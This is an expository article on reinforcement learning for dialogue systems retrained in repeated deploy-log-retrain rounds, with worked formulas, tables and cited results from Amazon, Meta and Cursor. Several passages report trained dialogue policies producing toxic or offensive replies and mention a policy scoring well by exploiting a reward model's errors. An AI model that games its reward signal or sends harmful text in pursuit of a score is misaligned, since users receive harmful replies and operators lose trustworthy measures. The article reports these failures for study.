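# Model-based and off-policy reinforcement learning for dialogue systems that are repeatedly retrained

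## Conversation as a decision problem and the cycle of retraining

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take. In a dialogue system, an action can be the sentence a chatbot writes, the prepared answer a reply selector picks, or the service to which a voice assistant hands a request. *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Kwan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) traces this view of dialogue to 1997, when Levin and co-workers treated the choice of a system's next move as a Markov decision process. This is the standard mathematical description of a series of decisions in which each one affects what comes after. The same description now covers large language models, which write their replies one word piece (a token) at a time.

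Companies that run conversational systems usually retrain them repeatedly. They deploy a version, record its conversations with users, train a new version on those conversations, and then deploy that one and repeat the process. Many of the possible failures, and many of the difficulties the algorithms have to handle, come from this cycle.

### Deploy, log, retrain, redeploy

Each pass through the cycle, called a round, begins when the operator deploys the current policy, the rule (usually a probability distribution) by which the system chooses its next reply given the conversation so far. Users talk to the system for some days or weeks, and the operator logs their conversations along with any sign of how they went, such as a purchase or a thumbs-up. Engineers then train a new policy on the log, with no user present, and deploy it to produce the next log.

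The log can be simple. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) splits each conversation into triples of the history, the model's response, and the user's next message. The next message is included because users often use it to react to the response, by asking for a revision or rephrasing the request.

Dialogue systems are trained in rounds because a conversational policy can write only one reply before it needs a person to respond. A model that trains on mathematics problems, by contrast, can write many attempts at one problem and have a program check them all. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Iterative Policy Optimization* that a trainer that updated the model during live conversations would have to wait for each customer to write back. Learning from real users is also expensive and slow, and Kwan and colleagues add that a poor early policy puts users off,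 which leaves few successful conversations to learn from.

The obvious substitute for real users is a user simulator, a program that produces the user's side of the conversation. Good simulators are hard to build and validate, and for many specialised tasks none exists. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report the same difficulty in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which describes a coding assistant made by the company Cursor. They find it much easier to simulate the computer the assistant works on than the person who directs it, so they train on real use instead.

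Rounds last from hours to weeks. In one experiment, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa received a new policy each week, and Meta released eight new versions of its social chat model in roughly nine months. Jackson and colleagues have cut the whole loop to about five hours. For an earlier product that suggests code as the programmer types, Cursor reports that it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a new version and collect the data for the next step. Speed matters because logged data starts to go out of date as soon as training changes the policy that produced it.

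The cycle can also run without anyone planning it. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, whose training data came partly from the web at a time when people were already posting the GPT-3 outputs they liked and discarding the rest. The paper proves that training on such a selection is a special case of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more probable in proportion to the reward that followed. The reward here is 1 for text that users keep and 0 for text they discard, with a weighting that corrects for which version of the model wrote it. Nobody wrote this reward down, so it is hard to inspect or adjust, which the paper describes as a serious safety risk.

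### Two production systems

Amazon's Alexa transcribes a spoken request and lists several possible interpretations. Its skill router then picks one interpretation and the "skill" that will handle it, such as a weather or shopping service. *Scalable and Robust Self-Learning for Skill Routing in Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems* (Kachuee, Nam and colleagues, 2022) describes how Amazon retrains this router on logged batches of its own decisions, with an estimate of user satisfaction as the reward. Each request counts as a separate decision, so the router does not plan across a conversation.

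*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's language models that write the replies of the AI characters people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta went through 15 versions from January 2024 onwards, seven before the public launch on 29 July 2024 and eight after. The paper dates the end of the work to April 2025 in some places and to September 2025 in another. Meta's stated aim is engagement, which it measures by how regularly and how much people use the characters.

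### State, reply, reward and return

The definitions come first at turn level, where one action is one whole reply. Let $x_t$ stand for what arrives from the user's side before the system's reply number $t$, and $a_t$ for that reply. The state is the full history up to that point:

$$s_t = (x_1, a_1, x_2, a_2, \ldots, x_t)$$

The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of sending reply $a$ in state $s$. We model the user's answer as a draw from an unknown distribution, $x_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$, which captures everything about how people respond. The reward $r_t = R(s_t, a_t, x_{t+1})$ may depend on this answer because often only the answer shows whether the reply succeeded, as when the customer writes back that the login works or buys the product.

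A system that looked only at $r_t$ would ignore the rest of the conversation. The return adds up the rewards from a given turn onward and gives later ones less weight. With $T$ replies in the conversation and a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

In an example support conversation, a customer cannot log in, and the system sends four replies. It asks which device she uses, asks what the error message is, suggests a password reset, and sends a working link. She confirms that the problem is gone. The reward is 1 after the fourth reply and 0 after each earlier one, and the discount factor is 0.9.

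| Reply | Reward | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Asks about the device | 0 | $0.9^3 = 0.729$ |
| 2. Asks for the error message | 0 | $0.9^2 = 0.81$ |
| 3. Suggests a reset | 0 | $0.9$ |
| 4. Sends the link | 1 | $1$ |

Each return is the reward at that turn plus 0.9 times the return of the next, so the first is $0 + 0.9 \times 0.81 = 0.729$. The numbers record what followed each reply, which is not the same as what the reply contributed. The question about the error message may have been a waste of time, and it still has a return of 0.81. One conversation cannot settle that. Many conversations can, and for averages over many conversations the theory has two functions:

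$$V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t], \qquad Q^\pi(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t, a_t]$$

The value function $V^\pi$ is the return to expect from state $s$ when policy $\pi$ writes all the replies. The exact $Q^\pi$ is the return to expect if the system sends reply $a$ now and $\pi$ writes the rest; the term Q-function also covers a trained estimate of it. The two functions depend on each other, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set out:

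$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q^\pi(s,a)], \qquad Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}[\,r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})\,]$$

Training tries to find a policy with a high value at the start of conversations, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s_1)]$.

An invented example for the same support desk shows how a Q-function accounts for later rewards. Opening with the question about the device leads to a solution at the fourth reply in 80% of conversations and to no solution in the rest, so its Q-value is $0.8 \times 0.729 \approx 0.583$. Sending the reset link straight away solves the problem at once in half of conversations and never in the rest, so its Q-value is 0.5. The question has the higher Q-value, even though its expected immediate reward is 0 and the link's is 0.5. If the current policy opens with the question 70% of the time and with the link otherwise, the value of the opening state is $0.7 \times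 0.583 + 0.3 \times 0.5 \approx 0.558$. Always opening with the question would raise it to 0.583.

Which opening is better depends on the discount. At 0.8 instead of 0.9, the question is worth only $0.8 \times 0.512 \approx 0.41$, and the link becomes the better opening. Setting the discount means deciding how many extra turns a higher chance of success is worth, which is as much a judgement about the product as a technical choice.

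The superscript $\pi$ denotes the policy that writes the later replies. A Q-function fit to last month's log estimates how conversations turn out under last month's policy, and the same opening reply can have a different value under a different policy.

### Whole replies and single tokens

Language models produce a reply one token at a time, and most of the software for training them works at token level, treating each token as an action. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as $(x, y_{1:t-1})$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{1:t-1}$ are the tokens so far. The action is the next token $y_t$, and the next state is $(x, y_{1:t})$. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

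| | Turn level | Token level |
|---|---|---|
| State | The conversation so far | The prompt and the unfinished reply |
| Action | A complete reply | One token from a vocabulary of, say, 128,000 |
| What comes next | The user's answer, which is uncertain | The same text with one more token, which is certain |
| Reward | Often only when the conversation ends | Usually once, when the reply ends |
| Discount | Below 1 (0.9 in the example) | Nearly always 1 |

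The reason for the last row is that a discount of 0.9 per token would leave the first token of a 100-token reply with a return of about 0.00003 for a reward of 1 at the end. Even a milder discount would make long replies worth less than short ones. Yang and colleagues note that this could be an easy way to control length, though few people have tried it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for training chatbots, goes further and removes the rest of the conversation from the problem. It uses a reward model, which is trained to score a reply as a person would. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a setup in which prompts come from a fixed collection, the whole completion counts as the action, and the completion has no influence on the next prompt. With only one turn, there is no horizon and nothing to discount. In the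 support desk example, the question about the device would be scored without regard to what it makes possible later, unless the score itself accounts for later turns. Jiang and colleagues' algorithm, IterPO, accounts for them by using a turn-level Q-function as the reward model for ordinary token-level training. Nie and colleagues accept the one-turn simplification. They take fixed partial conversations from recent traffic and train only the final response, so they don't have to simulate whole conversations.

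### Whose conversations the policy learns from

On-policy learning uses only data generated by the policy being trained, while off-policy learning uses data from a different policy, called the behaviour policy. In a retraining cycle, the behaviour policy is usually an earlier version of the same system. Levine and colleagues distinguish two settings in which learners reuse old data. In the classic off-policy setting, each new version keeps collecting data, which is pooled with the data from earlier versions. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has one fixed log and no contact with users until training is over. A wrong prediction about how users would respond to a certain reply then goes uncorrected, because the learner cannot test the reply.

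Jiang and colleagues call the cycle of deploying, logging and retraining batch-online. Training is offline within each round because the log does not grow while training runs. The cycle as a whole is online because each log comes from a newer policy, and users' reactions to that policy reveal some of the previous round's errors.

The log from a given round is on-policy for estimating the Q-function of the version that produced it, but for training the next version it is on-policy only until the first update. After an update, Cursor notes, the only available samples come from the previous policy, and getting new ones requires deploying the updated model to users. Jackson and colleagues give this as the reason for their five-hour cycle, and expect that older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it still helps. Training for the Alexa router, which runs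 weekly, treats the log as off-policy from the start and corrects for the difference mathematically.

Researchers use these labels loosely. PPO and GRPO, the two algorithms that dominate language-model training, take several update steps on each batch, so the later steps are strictly off-policy. Yang and colleagues still class both as on-policy because the drift within a batch is small. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) calls direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on a fixed set of preferred and rejected replies, an offline method. It calls iterative DPO on-policy because each round refreshes the data. If those refreshed replies came from a deployed system, "batch-online" would be more exact.

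A method can be on-policy at one level and off-policy at the other. When Meta's model trains on a stored conversation, it generates a new final reply, so the tokens in that reply are its own. But a previous version wrote the system's earlier turns, and the user was responding to that version. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that this may compromise the on-policy property, and they rely on recent prompts and short cycles to keep the mismatch small.

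The distinction between on-policy and off-policy learning affects what a system learns as well as how efficiently. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with Cliff Walking, a classic exercise in which the shortest route to a goal runs along the edge of a cliff. Q-learning, an off-policy method, learns the route along the edge because it values each step as though every later step will be perfect. SARSA, an on-policy method, learns a longer route away from the edge because its estimates include the random steps the learner occasionally takes. A support system faces a similar choice when a shortcut works only if none of its later replies goes wrong.

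### Three meanings of "model-based"

In reinforcement learning, a model-free method learns good actions directly from experience. A model-based method also learns how the environment behaves and uses that knowledge to plan. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes model-based methods as learning a local model of transitions and rewards and improving the policy against it. In a conversation, the environment is the user, so from here on "model-based" describes a dialogue system with a component that predicts how the user will respond. The first model-based deep learning system for task-oriented dialogue was Deep Dyna-Q, from 2018. According to Kwan and colleagues, it uses a "world model" to imitate users' responses and generate extra practice conversations, so it needs only a small number of real ones.

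Nearly all reinforcement learning on language models is model-free by this standard. There is little reason to model transitions at the token level, since the result of appending a token is already known. The uncertainty worth modelling is at the turn level, in how the user will reply. A Q-function predicts how well a conversation will go but not what the user will say, so methods that rely on it alone remain model-free.

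Some authors use "model-based" more loosely, to include methods that learn a reward model. This fits a textbook definition: *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) defines the model as the transitions $P$ together with the rewards $R$, and a reward model is a learned version of $R$. Shaik and Doboli (2025), in *An Overview and Discussion on Using Large Language Models for Implementation Generation*, accordingly classify RLHF as model-based. But a reward model cannot continue a conversation, so it can't be used to try out a reply and see where it leads. Yang and colleagues suggest an even broader reading, in which pretraining on text already counts as learning a model of language and most later reinforcement learning is therefore model-based. That may be a helpful way to think about pretraining, but it would remove the distinction between systems that predict their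 users' behavior and systems that don't.

Industry papers use "model-based" in a third sense. When Kachuee and colleagues call modern skill routing "model-based", they mean only that a machine-learning model, rather than hand-written rules, chooses the skill. In reinforcement learning terms, their router is model-free, because it learns from logged satisfaction scores which skill to pick and has no component that predicts what the user will say next.

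## How the policy chooses a reply

A dialogue policy can take five main forms, ranging from choosing an item on a fixed list to letting a language model write freely. The form matters for retraining because it determines which replies can appear in the next log and whether the operator can record each reply's probability.

### Choosing from a list

The simplest policy receives the conversation and a list of options. These can be prepared replies or, in Alexa's case, pairs of an interpretation and a skill. They can also come from several separate reply generators, as in MILABOT, a research chatbot from 2017. A trained network gives each option $a$ a score $f(s,a)$, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

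$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{k f(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{k f(s,a')}}$$

The system then draws one option at random with these probabilities. The multiplier $k$ sets how strongly the system favors options with high scores. At $k=0$ every option is equally likely, and as $k$ grows the top option gets nearly all the probability. At $k=2$, replies with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 get probabilities of 0.15, 0.26 and 0.59.

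### Staying close to a reference policy

A plain softmax treats all options as equal until the scores come in. That makes sense for a vetted list, but not for a language model, which has already learned that some replies are much more natural than others. Trainers want a higher reward without losing that knowledge, so they subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before training. The penalty is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. Leaving out the state for brevity, the goal is to maximise

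$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

The solution takes two steps. First define a candidate policy,

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this for $r(a)$ turns the objective into $\beta \log Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is at most zero, and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best policy is $\pi^*$, the reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, normalised.

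Suppose the base model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three replies, and their scores are again 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. With $\beta = 0.5$, the multiplier $1/\beta$ is 2. The weights are $0.6\,e^{0.4} \approx 0.895$, $0.3\,e^{1} \approx 0.815$ and $0.1\,e^{1.8} \approx 0.605$. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the fourth column.

| Reply | Score | Base probability | Multiplier 2 | Multiplier 10 |
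|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Expected score | | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| KL from the base | | 0 | 0.14 | 2.00 |

At a multiplier of 2, A is still the most likely reply even though it has the lowest score. At 10, the scores override the base model almost completely. In papers on guided generation, $\beta$ often denotes the multiplier itself, so a large $\beta$ means a strong penalty in some papers and a weak one in others.

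The softmax over a list is the special case in which the reference gives every option the same probability. For free text the formula still holds, but nobody can compute $Z$, because the sum runs over every possible reply. The other four forms avoid computing that sum in different ways.

### A manager that picks among experts

One approach is to limit the policy to a small set of options, as older task systems did. In those systems, a dialogue manager picks a dialogue act, such as a request for the travel date, and another component words it. This works only where designers can list the useful acts in advance. In *A Mixture-of-Expert Approach to RL-based Dialogue Management*, Chow, Tulepbergenov and colleagues (2022) replaced the acts with "experts", small language models that each write in a particular manner.

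All the experts share one encoder, which turns the conversation into a list of numbers, and one decoder, which turns such a list into a reply. Each expert has its own probability distribution over the numbers that go into the decoder. Reinforcement learning shifts that distribution towards replies with one trait, such as optimism or asking a question, using a reward that depends only on the expert's next reply. Only the manager plans ahead. It takes the encoded conversation and the candidate replies, and assigns each candidate a probability.

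In simulated conversations of up to five turns, Chow and colleagues' best manager achieved an average user sentiment of 0.12, against −0.05 for the general-purpose model without a manager. A language model trained word by word with REINFORCE scored −0.26, and its text was much less natural as measured by perplexity (169, against 83 for the manager's replies). The comparison is only suggestive, because the standard deviations are nearly as large as some of these gaps and the word-level model was also trained on extra rewards for its own style.

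*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Expert Dialogue Management* (Gupta, Chow and colleagues, 2023) studied how to train the manager from fixed logs. There were ten experts, one general-purpose and nine with traits that included empathy, rage and sorrow. Each expert wrote five candidates per turn, and the manager chose among the 50 with a softmax of their Q-values. The training data were film dialogue (the Cornell corpus) and casual Reddit conversations. In testing, the language model DialoGPT played the user for five turns, and the reward was a classifier's rating of the sentiment of each user message, from −1 to 1. The table gives average returns over 100 conversations, with standard errors.

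| How the manager learned | Reddit | Cornell |
|---|---|---|
| From immediate reward only | 4.3 ± 0.16 | 1.3 ± 0.17 |
| IQL, a standard offline method | 4.25 ± 0.12 | 1.47 ± 0.15 |
| SAIQL, which values every expert's candidates | 4.65 ± 0.06 | 2.61 ± 0.24 |
| FtLE, which values following each expert | 4.59 ± 0.07 | 3.51 ± 0.19 |
| MoE-VRL, which values switching between experts | 4.46 ± 0.10 | 3.62 ± 0.17 |

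The standard offline method did no better than a manager that ignored the future. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the standard methods may not have been planning. Methods that used the experts during training did better, most clearly on Cornell, and this is the paper's best evidence that planning across turns helped.

All the IQL and expert-based managers in the table predicted the user's next message for each candidate reply and scored that prediction. When managers used the Q-function alone, the best returns were 1.14 on Reddit and −0.39 on Cornell.

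Some of the returns are higher than the stated set-up allows, because five rewards of at most 1, discounted at 0.8, add up to at most 3.36. The paper probably reports undiscounted sums, which can reach 5. In that case, all the Reddit scores in the table are close to that maximum, so the differences between them mean little.

The results from human ratings were less clear. Eighty workers gave about 600 ratings of the Reddit systems. FtLE scored highest for fluency (0.88) and improvement in sentiment (0.76), but plain IQL was close behind (0.84 and 0.72). IQL also beat SAIQL and MoE-VRL on both measures, although they had beaten it in simulation. Each expert had only tens of millions of parameters, and many of the printed conversations are barely coherent, so the results may not apply to modern language models.

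### Training the language model itself

In the most common form today, the language model writes the reply itself, without a manager, drawing each token from its own probabilities until it draws one that ends the reply. Training adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward replies more probable. With a KL penalty, the optimum is the $\pi^*$ above, which a real training run only approximates.

The GPT models that Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023) used in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which allows about $10^{94}$ different replies of 20 tokens. Sodhi and colleagues found that simple training methods could still improve replies. One method fine-tunes the model only on replies with high returns. This makes good tokens more likely but does not directly make bad ones less likely, because it discards the low-scoring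 replies. Another, the Decision Transformer, adds the return to the model's input during training, and the operator then sets that input to the highest return when the system generates a reply. On three sets of task conversations, these methods produced 1.5% to 5% more replies that closely matched what the human agent had written.

### Reweighting tokens during generation

A fourth form leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts its probabilities as it writes. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, introduced a method of this kind, known as ILQL. A second network, trained on logged conversations, estimates the value $V(h)$ of the text so far and the value $Q(h,a)$ of adding token $a$. The difference is the advantage of that token. The policy multiplies each base probability by the exponential of the advantage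 and then normalises:

$$\pi(a \mid h) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)\, e^{\eta\,(Q(h,a) - V(h))}$$

$V(h)$ is the same for every token, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalised. This leaves the KL optimum with $Q$ in place of the reward and $\eta$ in place of $1/\beta$. It matches the optimum for whole replies exactly only if the value of an unfinished reply is $\beta \log \mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$, where the expectation is over the base model's possible completions. Developers often fit an ordinary average instead, so the result is approximate.

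Snell and colleagues identify a more serious source of error. The base model gives tiny probabilities to tokens that almost never occur in the data, and the value estimates for those tokens can be badly wrong. Suppose a token has a base probability of 0.0001 and an advantage wrongly estimated at 1, while all other advantages are 0. With $\eta = 10$, its weight is $0.0001\,e^{10} \approx 2.2$, and its probability rises to 69%. They suggest either cutting off unlikely tokens before reweighting or lowering the Q-values of tokens absent from the data, and they prefer the second.

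One test of ILQL used a game in which the system asks questions to identify an image. The score falls by 1 for each turn without a correct identification and by 2 whenever the other speaker answers "yes" or "no". ILQL scored −5.57, against −10.85 for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data and −7.48 for fine-tuning on the best games only. It also beat a version that sampled whole questions and ranked them by Q-value, and ran about four times faster. In customer service and booking conversations, however, Sodhi and colleagues found ILQL more useful for ranking finished replies than for guiding the choice of each token. Their reward measured a single reply's similarity to a human's, so the value of token-level guidance may depend heavily on the task.

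More recent work applies the same idea to larger models. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, distinguishes guiding each token from guiding larger steps, which often involves a search that keeps several partial replies. Liu, Li and colleagues tested both kinds of guidance in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025), using conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A 1-billion-parameter value model guided an 8-billion-parameter language model. They trained the value model on the language model's own replies, used it to generate better ones, then trained it again on those. With a search that kept the best partial replies, the second round of training raised the average reward from about 2.8 to 3.1, and a third added very little.

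GPT-4 preferred the guided replies to the base model's 77.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model trained with DPO. The test used 300 conversations, so sampling error alone is roughly 2.5 percentage points on each figure, and the lead over DPO is uncertain. The value model estimated how well the current reply would turn out, but the conversations were fixed histories, so the test did not measure how a user would respond to it.

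### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-$n$ sampling needs no token-level values. The base model writes $n$ complete replies, a reward model or Q-function scores them, and the system sends the one with the highest score. In the three-reply example with $n = 4$, the system sends reply C if it appears among the four draws, which has probability $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34$. It sends B if B appears and C does not, which has probability $0.9^4 - 0.6^4 \approx 0.53$, and otherwise sends A, with probability 0.13. The expected score is 0.60 and the KL divergence from the base model is 0.52. At the same divergence, the exponential formula gets an expected score of 0.62.

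Researchers often estimate the divergence as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 0.64 here. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares this estimate with the exact divergence. The two are close when $n$ is small enough, but the exact divergence levels off once the draws almost always include the best reply. In the example, it cannot exceed $\log 10 \approx 2.30$, because C has a base probability of 0.1. The formula gives 3.6 at $n = 100$, so an operator who relied on it would overestimate how far the policy had moved.

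A softer version draws $n$ replies and picks one at random, weighted by a softmax of their scores. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the distance between this method's distribution and the exponential optimum shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The bound is $\log(1 + c^2/n)$, where $c$ is the standard deviation of the exponentiated scores divided by their mean. For the three replies and $n = 8$, the bound is 0.04 at a multiplier of 2 but 0.69 at a multiplier of 10, so a large multiplier requires many more samples to reach the same bound.

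### Logging, rollback and harmful replies

| Form | Chooses from | Exploration | Probability in the log | Undoing a bad update | Harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | The listed options | Easy to set directly | Exact | Restore old scores or delete an option | Only what is on the list |
| Manager and experts | The candidates, such as 50 per turn | Across experts and wordings | Exact for the pick, given the candidates | Restore the manager or remove an expert | Anything an expert can write |
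| Trained language model | About 50,000 tokens per step | Falls as training concentrates probability | Exact, as a product over tokens | Restore the whole model | Anything the sampling settings allow |
| Reweighted tokens | The base model's tokens, often only the top few | Falls as the multiplier rises | Exact, after reweighting | Set the multiplier to 0 | What the base can write, possibly far more often |
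| Best-of-$n$ | $n$ complete replies | Falls as $n$ rises | Usually only an estimate | Set $n$ to 1 | What the base can write, at most $n$ times as often |

Later rounds need the probability of the chosen reply to correct for the difference between the old policy and the new one. For a language model, the operator must record this probability after applying any temperature setting or cut-off, since these change the distribution from which replies are drawn. When a manager chooses among experts' replies, the log must also include the candidates, because the same reply could appear alongside different candidates next time. If the experts change between rounds, the manager's probability alone is not enough for a full correction.

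The probability of sending a given reply is harder to log under best-of-$n$. It depends on the share of all possible replies that score lower, and for free text the operator can only estimate that share by sampling. The softer version avoids part of this problem, because if the operator stores all $n$ candidates, the softmax gives the exact probability of picking the final reply from among them.

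A fixed list protects best against harmful text because the system can send only replies that a person has approved, though it may still send one in the wrong situation. Experts provide much less protection. Gupta and colleagues print sample conversations that include crude sexual advice and offensive remarks about race, even though the manager's reward favored positive sentiment. They also warn that someone could deliberately train an expert to write violent or explicit content.

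Best-of-$n$ can make any kind of reply at most $n$ times as likely. If the base model writes something harmful once in a million replies, best-of-16 sends it at most 16 times in a million, however high the reward model scores it. The exponential formula's limit is much looser. With scores between 0 and 1 and a multiplier of 10, it can make a reply up to $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$ times as likely, so the same harmful reply could go out about 2% of the time.

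Snell and colleagues' experiments with Reddit comments show how much the reward matters. Harmless comments received a toxicity score of 0, moderately toxic ones −5 and toxic ones −10. ILQL scored 0 when trained on this measure. When trained on upvotes instead, it scored −5.00, worse than the −3.51 of a model that imitated the comments. The reported error for the −5.00 score was 0.00, which suggests that nearly every comment it wrote was moderately toxic.

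Value guidance can also make replies safer. Liu and colleagues tested value guidance on a version of Llama 3 with its safety training removed, using prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. It raised the share of safe replies from 65% to as much as 86%. They note that the method cannot find good replies that the base model is unlikely to write, so it could not supply a safe answer where the base model would almost never write one.

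### Why a near-deterministic policy starves the next round

Suppose 1,000 conversations reach a point where the system must choose among replies A, B and C. At a multiplier of 10, the log will contain about 943 conversations with C, 52 with B and 5 with A. If A solves the user's problem half the time, five conversations give an estimate of that rate with a standard error of 0.22, which is too imprecise to be useful. At a multiplier of 2, the log would contain about 387 conversations with A, and the standard error would be 0.025.

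This matters most when the scores are wrong. If C's score of 0.9 is a mistake, the next log will show that C does badly, but it will contain little evidence about what to send instead. If the policy always sends the top-scoring reply, the log will contain no evidence about the alternatives, and no statistical correction can recover the outcome of a reply that nobody received. Evidence is even scarcer for strategies that span several turns. A strategy that needs two replies in a row, each with a probability of 5%, will appear in only 2 or 3 of 1,000 conversations.

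A manager can have the same problem with its experts. Gupta and colleagues counted the experts chosen over about 200 turns. The manager trained with the worst of their offline methods relied heavily on a few experts, while those trained with IQL and MoE-VRL spread their choices more evenly. If an operator deployed the first of these managers and retrained it on its own log, it would have little data for learning when the rarely chosen experts help.

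Exploration lowers the expected score because some users receive replies that the system rates lower. In the example, reducing the multiplier from 10 to 2 lowers the expected score from 0.88 to 0.49. A mixture lowers it much less. If the system uses the sharp policy 95% of the time and the base model the other 5%, A appears about 35 times in 1,000 conversations instead of 5, and the expected score falls by less than 0.03. The operator still has to decide whether every reply in the mixture is safe enough to send to users.

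## Turning feedback into a reward model

Every form of policy in the last section relies on scores, which ultimately have to come from people. People can't rate every reply a policy tries during training, so operators collect a limited amount of feedback. They train a reward model on that feedback, and the new policy inherits the model's errors.

### What each kind of feedback measures

| Feedback | What it measures | What it misses |
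|---|---|---|
| Annotators' comparisons | Which of two replies a paid reader prefers | What the real user wanted, and whether the reply worked |
| Votes and emoji reactions | The opinion of users who chose to react | Everyone who said nothing |
| Continuing the conversation | Whether the user writes again | Why: interest, or a problem that remains |
| Rephrasing the request | Often, that the reply missed the point | Users who simply changed their minds |
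| Laughter and sentiment | The user's mood after the reply | Whether the reply was correct or useful |

The same signal can mean opposite things in different products. A user who keeps chatting with an AI character is probably enjoying it, while a customer who keeps writing to a support desk may still be locked out of their account.

At Meta, annotators either judge the last reply in a stored conversation ("static" annotation) or chat with the character and judge each reply as it comes ("interactive" annotation). Nie and colleagues then filter the pairs of replies by how much they differ in length and emoji count, so that the reward model does not simply learn to prefer longer replies.

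Votes are more direct but scarce. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, put a range of chatbots online with buttons for liking and disliking each reply. Even when asked, users voted too rarely to provide a good training signal, so the researchers computed 30 automatic measures, such as whether the user laughed, how positive the user sounded, and how closely the reply's wording matched the user's. They kept the measures that were higher for upvoted replies. Conversation length, a common measure of engagement, was not among them.

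Bots trained on these signals drew more laughter and positive sentiment from new users. But those users rated the two main trained bots 12.2 and 11.3 out of 35 in total, against 16.0 for a language model without this training, partly because the trained bots repeated themselves. The ratings hardly support Jaques and colleagues' conclusion that implicit signals work better than votes. Bots trained on a single signal scored 14.5 for votes, 14.4 for user sentiment, 14.3 for laughter and 15.5 for avoiding repetition, each with a margin of error of about 2.

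### From comparisons to scores

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each reply $y$ to a conversation $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one reply to the other:

$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

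A pointwise reward model is a network that reads one reply and outputs its score. For each pair in which an annotator chose $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$, training reduces the loss

$$L_{\text{point}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose a customer cannot log in, and an annotator prefers "Which device are you using?" to "Please try again later." An untrained reward model scores the question 0.4 and the other reply 1.2. The difference is −0.8, so the model assigns the annotator's choice a probability of 0.31, and the loss is 1.17. A gradient step raises the question's score and lowers the other reply's, and the gradient on each score has size $1 - 0.31 = 0.69$. If training swaps the two scores, the probability rises to 0.69, the loss falls to 0.37 and the gradient shrinks to 0.31. At a difference of 3 the gradient is only 0.05, so training concentrates on pairs that the model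 still gets wrong or barely gets right.

A pairwise model reads both replies together and outputs one number, $s(x,y_0,y_1)$, which is positive when it favors $y_0$. With $t = 1$ if the annotator chose $y_0$ and $t = 0$ otherwise, the loss is

$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\big[t \log \sigma(s) + (1-t)\log(1-\sigma(s))\big]$$

An output of 0.8 gives the same losses as before, 0.37 if the annotator chose $y_0$ and 1.17 if not. The pairwise model assigns no score to a single reply, so it can represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The lack of individual scores also makes it awkward to use as a reward, since ranking many replies takes many comparisons. Meta trains its policy with the pointwise model and uses both models to compare a new version with the old one, which makes it harder for the policy to score well by exploiting one model's errors.

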